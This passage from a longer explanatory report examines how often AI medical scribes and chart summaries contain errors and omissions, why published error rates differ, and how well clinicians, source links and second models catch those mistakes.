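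With the main model, it did so in 24.6% of cases for diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% for diagnoses that rarely do. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the common diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the rare ones. The models almost always described the diagnosis as possible rather than confirmed. Standard quality scores for the summaries showed no detectable change.

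The two models with the highest accuracy ratings on the original records also passed on the most overcalls. This may be because a more accurate model is more likely to pick up whatever the record contains, including a doubt that no doctor had. Using a more accurate model may therefore not protect against errors in the notes.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were genuine overcalls. Seven of those had reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary investigation or change the patient's management. These numbers are small and come from one reviewer. Because the researchers planted the diagnoses, the experiment can't show how often scribes produce overcalls in practice. They also used openly available models instead of the most capable ones, and tested only one round of AI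 reading AI output.

### The control doctors had already lost

Doctors often lack control of the notes they write now, although the worry about AI drafts assumes that they have it. One of the ten Australian doctors said that colleagues struggle to see a patient and write the notes in a 15-minute appointment. A nurse interviewed for *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* thought a scribe would help because doctors' notes "have too much copy and paste". A copied paragraph may contain last week's judgement about a patient whose condition has since changed, and a template can fill in examination findings that nobody thought about. One of the 38 doctors who tried the prototype believed that automation could be safer than copying and pasting.

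The headache example also favours the doctor because it assumes she had time to write a full note. If she were running 40 minutes late, she might write "Headaches 3 weeks, exam normal, review 2 weeks", leaving out the patient's fear, the sister and the reason for skipping the scan. The scribe's draft would at least include the family history.

Liu and colleagues' results complicate this defence a little, since copied text and boilerplate did less harm to the next AI summary than AI-written notes did. But they tested how a model handles repeated text, which doesn't address the case of a doctor who is too rushed to write down her reasons.

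A draft may also give the doctor more to base her judgement on. KFF Health News reported that Jeannine Urban, the patient in Pennsylvania, had her doctor's full attention because nobody was typing. One of the Australian doctors hoped to give the same attention by keeping his eyes off the screen. A doctor who is watching the patient might see how frightened she is and add that to the draft. Less exhausted doctors may also judge better. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* cites a study in which burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but it also notes a lack of prospective controlled research and raises the risk that clinicians lose autonomy.

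Not all clinicians notice the benefit. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, one said that the scribe made no difference to their empathy with the patient. Some who strongly preferred the scribe still feared that output they could not customise would erode their clinical voice. Another clinician might write notes the traditional way when rested and use AI when work piled up. That is a sensible way to ration effort, but the clinician would then be relying on AI drafts on the days when they had the least time to correct them.

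## How often the drafts are wrong, and in what ways

Published error rates for AI clinical summaries run from about 1% to more than 90%, largely because researchers count different things. In a strict 2026 count, about a third of the notes written by commercial AI scribes contained at least one error, and most of the errors could plausibly have affected a patient's care. Clinicians are therefore right to expect mistakes. Some kinds of error can be fixed technically, but wrong drugs and missing facts still turn up in tests of current products. It is therefore less clear that most of the clinicians at Erasmus MC were right to assume that mistakes are limited to a system's early days.

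### Why published rates differ

Much of the difference comes from whether the error rate counts sentences or whole notes. Suppose 1% of the sentences in AI drafts are wrong, and errors in different sentences are independent. The chance that a 30-sentence note has no errors is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74%, so about 26% of notes contain at least one error. A vendor could therefore report an error rate of 1%, and a critic 26%, for the same notes.

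In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same notes. A hundred such notes would contain about 30 wrong sentences. If a scribe misheard a drug name and repeated it in a note's history, assessment and plan, that note would have three wrong sentences, and all 30 might be in just ten notes. A hospital that knows only the error rate per sentence therefore can't work out how many notes have errors.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest count by sentence, which Asgari and colleagues published in 2025. Fifty doctors annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of notes as 450, which works out to about 29 sentences each. If the errors were independent, about 35% of the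 notes would contain at least one hallucination. The doctors also found an omission rate of 3.45%. That is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, because a missing fact has no sentence in the note to count, so it can't be added to the hallucination rate.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose a patient says she takes metformin and the draft adds that she has type 2 diabetes. One reviewer might call this a hallucination because nobody said it, while another might accept it as a reasonable inference because metformin is mainly a diabetes drug. Vachhani and colleagues, a vendor's research team cited by Fox and colleagues, scored the same notes both ways, changing nothing else. The rate of flagged errors fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when they counted clinically reasonable inferences as supported.

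A threshold for severity can have a similar effect. One vendor advertised that its product captured 90.2% of the information it should, but counted a gap as a defect only if it was major or critical. Clinicians can also disagree about what counts as an error. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement scored 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

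### A count of errors in three commercial scribes

In their own study, a preprint from August 2026, Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial ambient scribes. Of the consultations, 57 were British primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, and 45 were American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of them planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C worked from the audio. Scribe A worked from a transcript, so it didn't have to recognise speech, and it produced two notes per consultation. In total, the scribes produced 565 notes, most of them in August 2026.

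Language models did most of the error checking. One model went through every note 12 times, looking for one kind of error on each of the first 11 passes and for any other errors on the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of these, and a third decided when they disagreed. This panel upheld 618 errors in 177 notes (31.3%).

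Several passes could find the same error, so there were fewer than 618 separate errors. The researchers' lowest estimate is about 265. Even that many, spread at random, would have put at least one error in about 37% of notes, so the errors did cluster to some extent.

The planted details did not inflate the overall error rate. Notes from the invented consultations had the lowest rate, below those from the American visits (28.3% of notes) and the British recordings (43.4%). But none of the scribes had access to a patient record, and they sometimes made up a name, sex or date that a scribe connected to the record might have looked up. Without those errors, the overall rate falls to 24.8%.

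The researchers had told the panel to reject a possible error if there was any defensible way to do so, and they then tested how much this strictness mattered. For a sample of 115 notes, they compared the panel's verdicts with those of each model alone. They also asked the stricter model to review the same possible errors again, this time with a lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record.

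| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model alone, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient model alone, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model alone, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

So the same notes can have an error rate of 28% or 97%. The 70% that Kuhn cites for another study therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the software in that study was worse.

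Fox and colleagues say that neither figure is the true rate, though clinicians may be closer to the lenient standard. A physician co-author reviewed 21 of the errors the panel had upheld, without knowing the verdicts, and agreed with 20. An independent clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample. But between them they also reviewed 13 possible errors that the panel had rated important and then rejected, and they judged all 13 genuine. They may have been inclined to accept whatever they were shown. If they weren't, 31% is a low estimate for these notes.

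The average is not an estimate for any particular hospital, because real consultations are longer and messier than those tested and the mix of sources affects the result. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the three products, partly because Scribe A, which did best, had a transcript to work from.

### Wrong doses, invented examinations and other errors

The largest group of errors, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medication. One clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. Another note replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from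 someone having a heart attack.

As with the aspirin allergy, the scribes sometimes filled in missing information with made-up details. One note called a patient whose name was inaudible "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of these consultations, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the note included an examination section describing the rash.

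Other notes recorded plans as if they had already been carried out. They listed an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as done when the patient still had to arrange it with reception, and they recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. When one clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, two of the products recorded the thumb splint as fitted.

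The researchers graded 617 of the errors and judged 476 of them critical, meaning they would plausibly change what a clinician does or affect the patient's safety. That share is high partly because earlier steps had removed most of the trivial errors. Clinicians who graded samples of the errors did not always agree with these grades.

Similar errors occur with real patients, though the cases reported here don't show how often. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* covers a warning from Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients. In one case, a scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which means no damage to the coating of the nerves. In another, a scribe swapped a prescribed drug for one with a similar name. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, Rebecca Andrews,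 a physician at UConn Health, describes a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein. The scribe wrongly inferred that she was vegetarian.

### Tests of twenty approved scribes in Ontario

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province chose the AI scribes that its health providers can buy. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals then assessed the notes the vendors sent back.

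All 20 approved vendors had submitted notes with inaccuracies. Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine included made-up information, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests, or a statement that there were "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six missed them in both, which means 23 of the 40 notes lacked such details.

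The 60% figure is the share of approved scribe vendors that got a drug wrong, not the share of prescriptions that were wrong, and each vendor wrote only two notes. All the vendors used the same recordings, so a single drug name that was hard to hear could account for all twelve mistakes, but the auditor does not name the drug.

On the other hand, the test conditions favoured the vendors. They produced the notes on their own premises, away from the evaluators, and could have run each recording several times and sent the best result, although they attested that they had not edited the notes. The mistakes had little effect on who won approval. Accuracy made up 4% of the total score, with no minimum, so a vendor could have scored zero for it and still qualified. Doctors in Ontario have guidance to review the notes, and the province seems to have relied on that more than on choosing an accurate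 scribe.

### How common omissions are

Kahl and colleagues asked ten physicians at the University of California San Diego to try a chart summary tool built into Epic, a widely used electronic record system. The physicians tested it on recent patients' records in August and September 2024, before the hospital introduced it, and wrote comments on 147 summaries. They mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information five times.

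One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although the tool had been given a note recording this. One of the five errors was to describe a narrowing of the aortic valve as "moderate" when it was "severe" in the cardiology note. A doctor who relied on that word might delay a referral that the patient needed.

The comments can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the physicians chose what to write about. They made more positive comments (71) than complaints about omissions. But they complained about omissions nine times as often as about false statements, even though omissions are harder to notice.

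In most audits of ambient scribes, omissions account for more than half of the errors. Fox and colleagues cite one audit of two commercial products, in which omissions made up 54% of one product's errors and 83% of the other's, and another of five products, in which they made up 76%. Their own figure, however, is only 23%.

The low figure probably reflects how the panel judged possible errors more than how the scribes performed. The panel upheld 24.6% of possible fabrications but only 6.1% of possible omissions. A reviewer can confirm a fabrication by checking that nobody said it in the transcript, but confirming an omission requires deciding that the fact belonged in the note, which is often debatable. The panel also rejected some omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, though a clinician who looks for an allergy in the allergy section and finds nothing might still call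 it missing. If the panel had upheld omissions at the same rate as fabrications, omissions would have been its largest category.

### Are clinicians' own notes any better?

Doctors make mistakes too, so a hospital deciding whether to use an AI scribe needs to know how the scribe's notes compare with the ones doctors would otherwise write. Fox and colleagues did not have clinicians write notes for their 142 consultations, so their study doesn't provide this comparison.

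A team led by the Veterans Health Administration compared notes by 11 AI scribes with notes by clinicians and published the results in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) gives the main result in its title. The researchers recorded five simulated primary care visits, and for each one the 11 scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from the recording, according to NEJM Clinician. Six raters, who did not know who or what had written each note, scored it on accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and other qualities.

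The clinicians' notes scored higher than the AI scribes' on every quality. The gap was largest for a patient with acute low back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3, The Hospitalist reports. Some recordings were deliberately difficult. Two had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the patient and clinician wore masks. The scribes were less consistent than the clinicians in these conditions, according to TechTarget.

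The comparison was fair to the scribes in one respect, because the clinicians also had only the audio. But the clinicians were writing for a study, presumably without patients waiting. The scale also measures more than errors, so a disorganised note can score badly even if everything in it is true.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in an outpatient service, had the opposite result. It compared 18 pairs of notes, each pair written by a clinician and an AI scribe about the same appointment. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate (4.83 out of 5, compared with 4.67), but the scribe's were more thorough (4.56, compared with 3.94) and better organised.

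Eighteen pairs is a small sample, and the two results may not conflict. The outpatient trial compared the scribe with the notes clinicians currently write, which may be more hurried than notes they write for a study.

A vendor's own comparison (Palm and colleagues, 2025) found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters. Fox and colleagues suspect that the surprisingly high 20% reflects the measure, a single yes-or-no question, as much as the notes. If so, the 31% is doubtful too.

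*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison for chart summaries. Seven British family doctors wrote 70 fictional patient records, each covering the patient's last ten contacts with the practice. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and one of the doctors each condensed every record into about 100 words for a clinician to read before seeing the patient. Three other doctors from the group rated both summaries without being told who had written them.

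The raters scored the doctors' summaries slightly higher overall, at 7.39 out of 10 compared with 7.00 for the AI summaries. But they were more likely to say they could accept the AI summary for clinical use without edits, and thought it less likely to omit something important. Accuracy was about the same, with 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the doctors'.

The AI's weakness was that it included unnecessary material. Raters agreed that the doctor's summary contained nothing superfluous in 92% of ratings, compared with 41% for the AI's. Including more may help explain why the AI left out less that mattered. Doctors who prefer short notes, like one of the surgeons in Rotterdam, might not think fewer omissions are worth the extra length.

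The same seven doctors, all authors of the paper, wrote the records and the summaries and did the rating. They correctly guessed whether a person or the AI had written a summary about 90% of the time, so the rating was hardly blind. The records were also fictional, with ten entries each, and much tidier than the charts in San Diego.

Still, the study raises a problem with comparing AI to a careful human. The doctors took a median of seven minutes to read a record, and a standard British appointment lasts ten minutes. In an ordinary clinic, a doctor who doesn't use the AI summary may have no summary and may read only the last two or three entries, and so could miss more than the AI does.

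### Do errors belong to the early phase?

In San Diego, 27 of the comments concerned technical limits, particularly on length. The tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), including both the notes and the summary. For one patient, this meant it could summarise only two notes. Kahl and colleagues point out that GPT-5.1, which is no longer new, can take in 400,000 tokens. A current tool should therefore rarely leave out a fact because the note containing it did not fit.

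Connecting a scribe to the patient's record should likewise prevent most of the invented names. Other errors depend on the product's setup. Scribe A made all 53 errors in which a note left out the diagnosis the clinician had just stated, and it made them in both of its templates, so its maker may be able to fix them by changing the format. The San Diego tool gave the model the same instructions for emergency doctors and family doctors, who look for different things in a record. Kahl and colleagues think this caused some of the omissions, and that separate instructions for each specialty would help.

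But omissions have persisted through several generations of software. In an early study that Kahl and colleagues cite, 47 of 100 AI summaries of emergency department visits left out clinically relevant information. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six scribes for Canadian primary care, rated all their notes good to excellent but still found persistent omissions. The notes from August 2026 also had omissions. Giving the software room for more text doesn't solve this, because the San Diego tool left out facts even from notes it had read.

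Scribes have also continued to record the wrong drug. The Ontario test was part of a purchasing process that led to an approved list in April 2025, and more than a year later Fox and colleagues found a scribe that had changed ibuprofen to nifedipine. Scribes also still omit small words that reverse a meaning, such as the "null" in the English test result.

The same kinds of error persist, but they may not be as frequent as before. Fox and colleagues, who used a strict panel of models as reviewers, found an omission in 15.4% of notes. In a 2024 pilot that they cite, physicians who assessed 356 of their own AI notes reported accidental omissions in 18%. Comparing these rates doesn't show how much scribes improved in the two years between the studies, because a change of reviewer can move a rate by far more than three percentage points. A fair test would run the same recordings through an older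 and a newer version of one scribe and have the same reviewers judge both. Fox and colleagues have published their method, so others could do this with future versions.

The clinicians in Rotterdam may have meant only that a system makes mistakes while it is new to a hospital. Adjusting templates and instructions in the first months could well reduce errors. But noise, accents and several people talking at once come with the patients, so they don't diminish as a hospital gains experience. An NHS trust's evaluation of four scribes, which Fox and colleagues also cite, found that accuracy depended more on the clinical setting than on the product. A hospital that tests a scribe in a quiet clinic and then extends it to the emergency department might therefore see more errors than it did in the pilot.

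Current scribes seem far from accurate enough to make checking their drafts a waste of time. In the earlier invented example, checking was clearly worthwhile when one draft in 20 had a serious error. In Fox and colleagues' sample, 31% of notes had errors and most of those errors were graded critical, so probably more than one note in 20 had a serious error.

If the error rate does fall, a hospital may have trouble knowing when it is low enough, because the product can change after the hospital tests it. None of the three scribes had a version number available to the researchers, who could identify what they had tested only by the date.

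## Whether checking catches the errors, and what makes it easier

Clinicians miss many of the errors in AI drafts, even when their only task is to check them. In one experiment, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. Doctors may do better with notes about visits they remember, but there is little evidence on that. Links to the source make checking easier, and a second model can flag some mistakes, but many errors are still missed with either method.

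The number of errors left in signed notes equals the number in the drafts times the share reviewers miss. If a scribe makes 300 errors in 1,000 drafts and reviewers miss 70% of them, 210 errors stay in the record. Halving the share missed would help as much as halving the scribe's errors. This is a simplification, because reviewers can also add errors, and those who seldom find a mistake may read less closely.

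### How many errors reviewers catch

Biro and colleagues had physicians review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, as Fox, Markham and colleagues report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to their count of errors in three commercial scribes. At that rate, physicians would miss 200 to 225 of the 300 errors.

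The catch rate for messages may not apply to summaries, however, because a reply to a patient is usually short and answers a particular question. A doctor's memory of a visit should also help her check the visit note, but it won't help her check a summary of an unfamiliar chart. Doctors could therefore catch a larger share of errors in visit notes than in messages, and a smaller share in chart summaries.

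Fox and colleagues also collected results from studies of other clinical texts. In one, two physicians judged whether each text was correct or contained a single wrong statement. They were right 81% and 69% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They had no source document, so they could only find statements that looked medically wrong. In another study, clinicians who had the source next to the text found 50.4% of the omissions. Fox and colleagues consider this figure an optimistic upper bound. A doctor in a busy clinic may not have the whole source open or have time to read it.

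In the most encouraging result, human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to research cited in *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare. About one in eight errors therefore remained, compared with at least two in three in the message experiment. But a language model's mistakes may be harder to spot than a speech recognizer's, because they tend to read well, while a misheard word often makes a sentence look odd.

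None of these figures comes from doctors checking AI notes about their own visits, though hospitals do ask doctors to rate such notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the pilot behind the 18% omission rate in the previous section, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. Such a survey counts only the errors doctors notice, so researchers plant a known number of errors to measure how many doctors miss.

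### Why careful readers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) describes it among nine ophthalmologists at an eye hospital in India. The doctors answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: by writing from scratch, by editing a draft from GPT-4o, or by telling the model what to change. One draft said that patients could wash their hair after a week. The doctor who reviewed it would have said two weeks, but left the draft unchanged because it was "not completely wrong".

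These drafts were replies to patients, not summaries, but a doctor could treat a summary the same way. She might accept a description of a patient's pain that she would have worded differently, and later accept one that is slightly wrong. Another of the ophthalmologists worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

Accepting a draft isn't always a mistake, though. Other doctors in the study, who didn't know how their colleagues had produced the answers, rated the edited drafts more accurate, more complete and less harmful than the answers written from scratch. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven of the edited drafts. The drafts were often better than what a doctor wrote unaided, so the doctors had good reason to trust them, but some were still wrong. One told patients that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery, and a doctor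 had to correct it.

Fluent writing makes errors harder to catch because it removes a warning sign. When a colleague's note is full of typos and half-finished sentences, a reader may suspect that the facts are careless too. A language model can state a wrong fact as smoothly as a right one. The junior doctors in Ireland could spot "axial dressing" because the phrase made no sense. But when a note replaces ibuprofen with nifedipine, the drug is real and the sentence reads normally, so a reader has to know what the patient takes to notice the error.

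Omissions are even harder to spot, as Kuhn noted, because nothing in the draft points to them. A doctor can question a draft that names the wrong antibiotic in a patient's allergies, but if the draft leaves out an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, she has to remember it or check the draft against a list of what every note should contain.

Biro and colleagues' results complicate this, because the physicians they studied caught omissions at about the same rate as factual errors. One possible reason is that a patient's question gives the reviewer a rough list of what the reply should cover, which a ten-page chart does not. Or people may miss so many false statements that they don't miss omissions much more often.

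### Drafts that doctors leave unchanged

When the ophthalmologists could edit a draft directly, they left 110 of 144 drafts unchanged. They took an average of 28 seconds per answer, compared with 52 seconds to write one from scratch. The drafts they edited took 50 seconds each, so nearly all the time saved came from the unchanged ones, which implies that those took about 21 seconds each. In that time a doctor can read roughly 60 words but can't look much up.

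*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live trials of AI-drafted messages, by contrast, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. The time savings were inconsistent. A doctor using a live system can ignore a draft she dislikes and write her own reply, whereas the ophthalmologists had to start from the draft. The ophthalmologists also had no patient waiting for the answer, which may have made them less careful.

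In the survey of British family doctors in *Ambient AI in primary care*, about one in six users (16%) said they corrected 10% of their visit notes or fewer. An unchanged note may be accurate, but Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 31% of notes from commercial scribes. If the family doctors' drafts had a similar error rate, those who corrected at most 10% would have left at least two-thirds of the faulty notes uncorrected. This estimate is very rough because the products and consultations differ, and the doctors estimated their own habits.

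Researchers seldom measure how long review takes. *For the record* reports an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft in simulations. At that rate, a doctor who sees 26 patients a day would spend almost two hours editing. This saves time only if she used to spend longer writing the notes herself. Reviewers in a simulation may also be slower than doctors who know the software and have another patient waiting.

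### When full checking uses up the time saved

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* that better drafts may not save doctors time, because a doctor who is fully responsible for a text has to verify all of it, however accurate it is. They call this the accountability paradox.

An AI draft saves the time it would take to write the text, minus the time spent verifying and correcting the draft. If a report takes 15 minutes to write, and its AI draft takes 12 minutes to verify and three to correct, the draft saves nothing. If the model makes no mistakes, the doctor saves the three minutes of correction but still spends 12 minutes verifying, because she can't know the draft is correct until she has checked it.

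Zhang and colleagues tested their system with three physicians, who reviewed 24 reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. Each report appeared on one page, with charts of the patient's readings beside the sentences they supported. The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content on average. They found one minor safety concern and no critical ones. They rated the drafts 4.86 out of 10, where 5 meant as good as the reports they wrote by hand.

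They also rated the time and effort saved at 4.79 on the same scale, which is statistically indistinguishable from no saving. The paper says that review time was comparable to writing by hand, but it reports no review timings, so the evidence for the paradox is a questionnaire answer. The three physicians also disagreed, with average ratings of 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38.

The pilot also doesn't show that responsibility was the cause, because it had no comparison group of physicians who reviewed the same drafts without being responsible for them. The physicians could have been slow because the interface was new to them or because 14 of the 24 cases were urgent. Nobody planted errors in the drafts, so the lack of critical problems may mean that the drafts were good or that the reviewers missed something.

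The argument is still useful because it explains why a hospital can buy a more accurate scribe and find that careful doctors save little extra time. But it depends on how long checking takes compared with writing. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician on Reddit who always reads the AI summary of a record, checks it and adds what is missing. The clinician estimated that the tool had at least halved the time the task took. Another physician on Reddit gave up on AI scribes because every note still needed review and editing.

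As the surgeon in Rotterdam showed, people don't always check all the work they are responsible for. A doctor with too little time can check everything and run late, or check less and let more errors through. The paradox describes the first choice, and automation bias makes the second more tempting.

Zhang and colleagues would like systems to support selective checking, for example by showing where the model is least confident. Doctors' experience can also suggest where to look. In the survey of British family doctors, 38% said the scribe made more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% said so for patients with complex histories. But selective checking means accepting some errors in the unchecked parts, which conflicts with a rule that the doctor must verify every line.

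### When the reviewer can't really check

The accountability paradox depends on the doctor being able to verify the text given enough time. Atiku and colleagues look at cases where she can't, and use the term "oversight asymmetry" for when someone must verify and correct an AI text but lacks the knowledge, time or authority to do so effectively.

To diagnose it, they compare what the reviewer is responsible for, and how hard the text is to verify, with three things the reviewer needs:

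- access to the records and knowledge of the patient that the check requires
- enough time in practice
- the power to do something about a problem, both in this text and in the system that produced it

A shortage counts only if it stops the reviewer from finding a problem, correcting it, raising it with someone else or having good grounds to approve the text. An AI error or a complaint about workload is not enough on its own. The same task can be reasonable for one person and unreasonable for another. One junior doctor in Ireland proposed having an intern check a whole team's ward-round notes. The intern may be able to verify the notes for patients they saw, but not for patients on other wards.

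Almost any doctor can edit a draft, so it is easy to overlook whether she has the authority to change the software that produces it. In the count of commercial products, one scribe's template repeatedly left out diagnoses. A doctor might be able to add the diagnosis to each note but not change the template. She would then have to make the same correction every day until someone with control of the software fixed it.

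One of the Reddit threads describes a clinician in inpatient rehabilitation who received a well-written AI discharge summary from another hospital. The summary listed the drugs that doctors had started, but didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant. It also didn't say whether the patient had had a seizure. The clinician could confirm from the medication record that the patient had received the drugs, but would have needed the original notes or someone who had treated the patient to find out why.

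Atiku and colleagues' evidence for the concept is thin. They analysed 64 Reddit threads, but only seven were about AI documentation or communication. Their findings on checking come mainly from four threads. Most of the other threads were about discharging patients, many of them newborns, and about nurses' workload. Reddit users may not be who they say they are, and people with a complaint may be more likely to post. They did not observe any hospital using AI to discharge newborns, and they present their conclusions as ideas to test.

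The threads therefore can't show how common oversight asymmetry is. The concept is more useful for deciding what to ask before a hospital makes someone the reviewer, such as whether that person will have the source and the time to read it. If they have neither, their signature adds little protection for the patient, and they may get the blame if something goes wrong.

### Links from the summary to the record

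Provenance links help with access and time because they take the reader straight to the source. To create them, the click-to-inspect tool that Parambath and colleagues tested divides the source note into sentences. A language model converts each sentence of the note and the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then calculates how similar the lists are, with a maximum score of 1. It links each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the note and labels the match "verified" if the score is at least 0.70.

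This measures similarity, not whether the note supports the statement. "History of stroke" and "no history of stroke" are about the same subject and share most of their words, so they could get a high score despite contradicting each other. The team chose the 0.70 threshold after clinicians reviewed examples, but did not formally validate it. A doctor who relies on the label without opening the note could therefore accept a false statement as verified.

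The tool also shows only one source sentence, even if the summary sentence draws on several. Suppose the summary says a patient stopped warfarin in March because of a bleed. The link might lead to a sentence that confirms the date but doesn't mention the bleed. The reader would have to search the rest of the note for the reason, or assume the summary was right.

The 46 doctors and medical students gave the tool an average of 86.25 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, and said they could check the statements that mattered without losing their place. But Parambath and colleagues did not count how many errors the participants found. A link helps when a statement looks suspicious enough to click on, but if the summary gives a plausible but wrong dose, the reader may never open the source.

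*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether summaries with references helped doctors find the right answer. Eight physicians each reviewed the records of the same eight patients with heart failure and answered 19 questions about each patient. They had only the record for some patients, and for others they also had an AI summary with references at the bottom giving the type and date of each source note.

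| | Record only | Record and AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 10.30 minutes | 9.45 minutes |
| Correct answers | 88.1% | 86.7% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. When physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. That share was lowest, at 27.6%, for the question about reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. It was 51.7% for the question about diuretic doses. Physicians who used the summary for more questions tended to finish faster.

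The references let the physicians check the summary, but for most questions they didn't go back to the record. This did no measurable harm, because answers from the summary were about as accurate as answers from the record (88.0% and 86.4%), though the physicians may have used the summary for the easier questions. Verma and colleagues didn't plant any serious errors, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if a summary had contained one.

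The physicians valued the references but disliked scrolling to the bottom of the page to use them, and suggested making the source appear when they hovered over a reference. Clickable sentences like those in Parambath and colleagues' tool would remove the need to scroll. Several of the Reddit users also said that a summary was useful because it linked to the source notes. One, a self-described paediatric anaesthetist, often had only minutes to read a child's long record before urgent surgery and used the summary as a starting point.

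Links to source notes don't reveal errors in the notes themselves or omissions from the summary. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, diagnoses that the researchers had added to notes as possibilities sometimes reached the discharge summary. A reader who followed a link from one of these diagnoses would find a note that supported it, and would need to question the note as well to discover that the doctor had never seriously considered the diagnosis.

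### Checking numbers separately

Numbers are worth checking separately, because a small change can matter and software can compare them exactly. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) reports several such mistakes in a cancer-care app. Patients used the app to record their symptoms, medication, weight and other readings, and a language model summarised the data for clinicians. One summary gave a patient's weight as 93 kg when the recorded value was different. Another described a chemotherapy appointment as upcoming when it had already taken place.

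A simple check could flag any number in the summary that didn't appear in the source. That would catch the wrong weight if 93 appeared nowhere in the patient's data, but not if she had weighed 93 kg a month earlier or had a heart rate of 93. A better check would compare the weight in the summary with the latest entry in the weight field. This is possible for data from an app or a laboratory, where each value has a label and a date.

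Checking numbers is harder with an ambient scribe. If speech recognition transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the note matches the transcript and the check passes, so the clinician still has to remember what dose she said. A number check also can't find a dose that is missing from the note, and it could miss the chemotherapy mistake, where the only error might be the word "upcoming".

With Dannenberg's list of source sentences that contain numbers, described earlier, the clinician compares the numbers herself. This is slower than an automatic check, but she can see which drug or test each number belongs to. She may also notice a number that should be in the summary but isn't.

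### Using a second model to check the first

Ahmad and colleagues also had a second model, made by Mistral, score 103 of the cancer-app summaries. It gave them an average of 0.944 out of 1 for faithfulness to the data and 0.992 for factual accuracy. The researchers then read the 23 summaries that scored less than 1 for faithfulness. They found wrong dates and values, and insufficiently supported claims that a symptom was improving or had gone away.

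Some scores were misleading. Some summaries got low marks for completeness mainly because they didn't repeat the patient's name after the first sentence, which the instructions to the model had required. The second model marked one date as an error because the summary had "21 November" and the data had "21 November 2025", which looks more like a mistake by the second model than an error in the summary.

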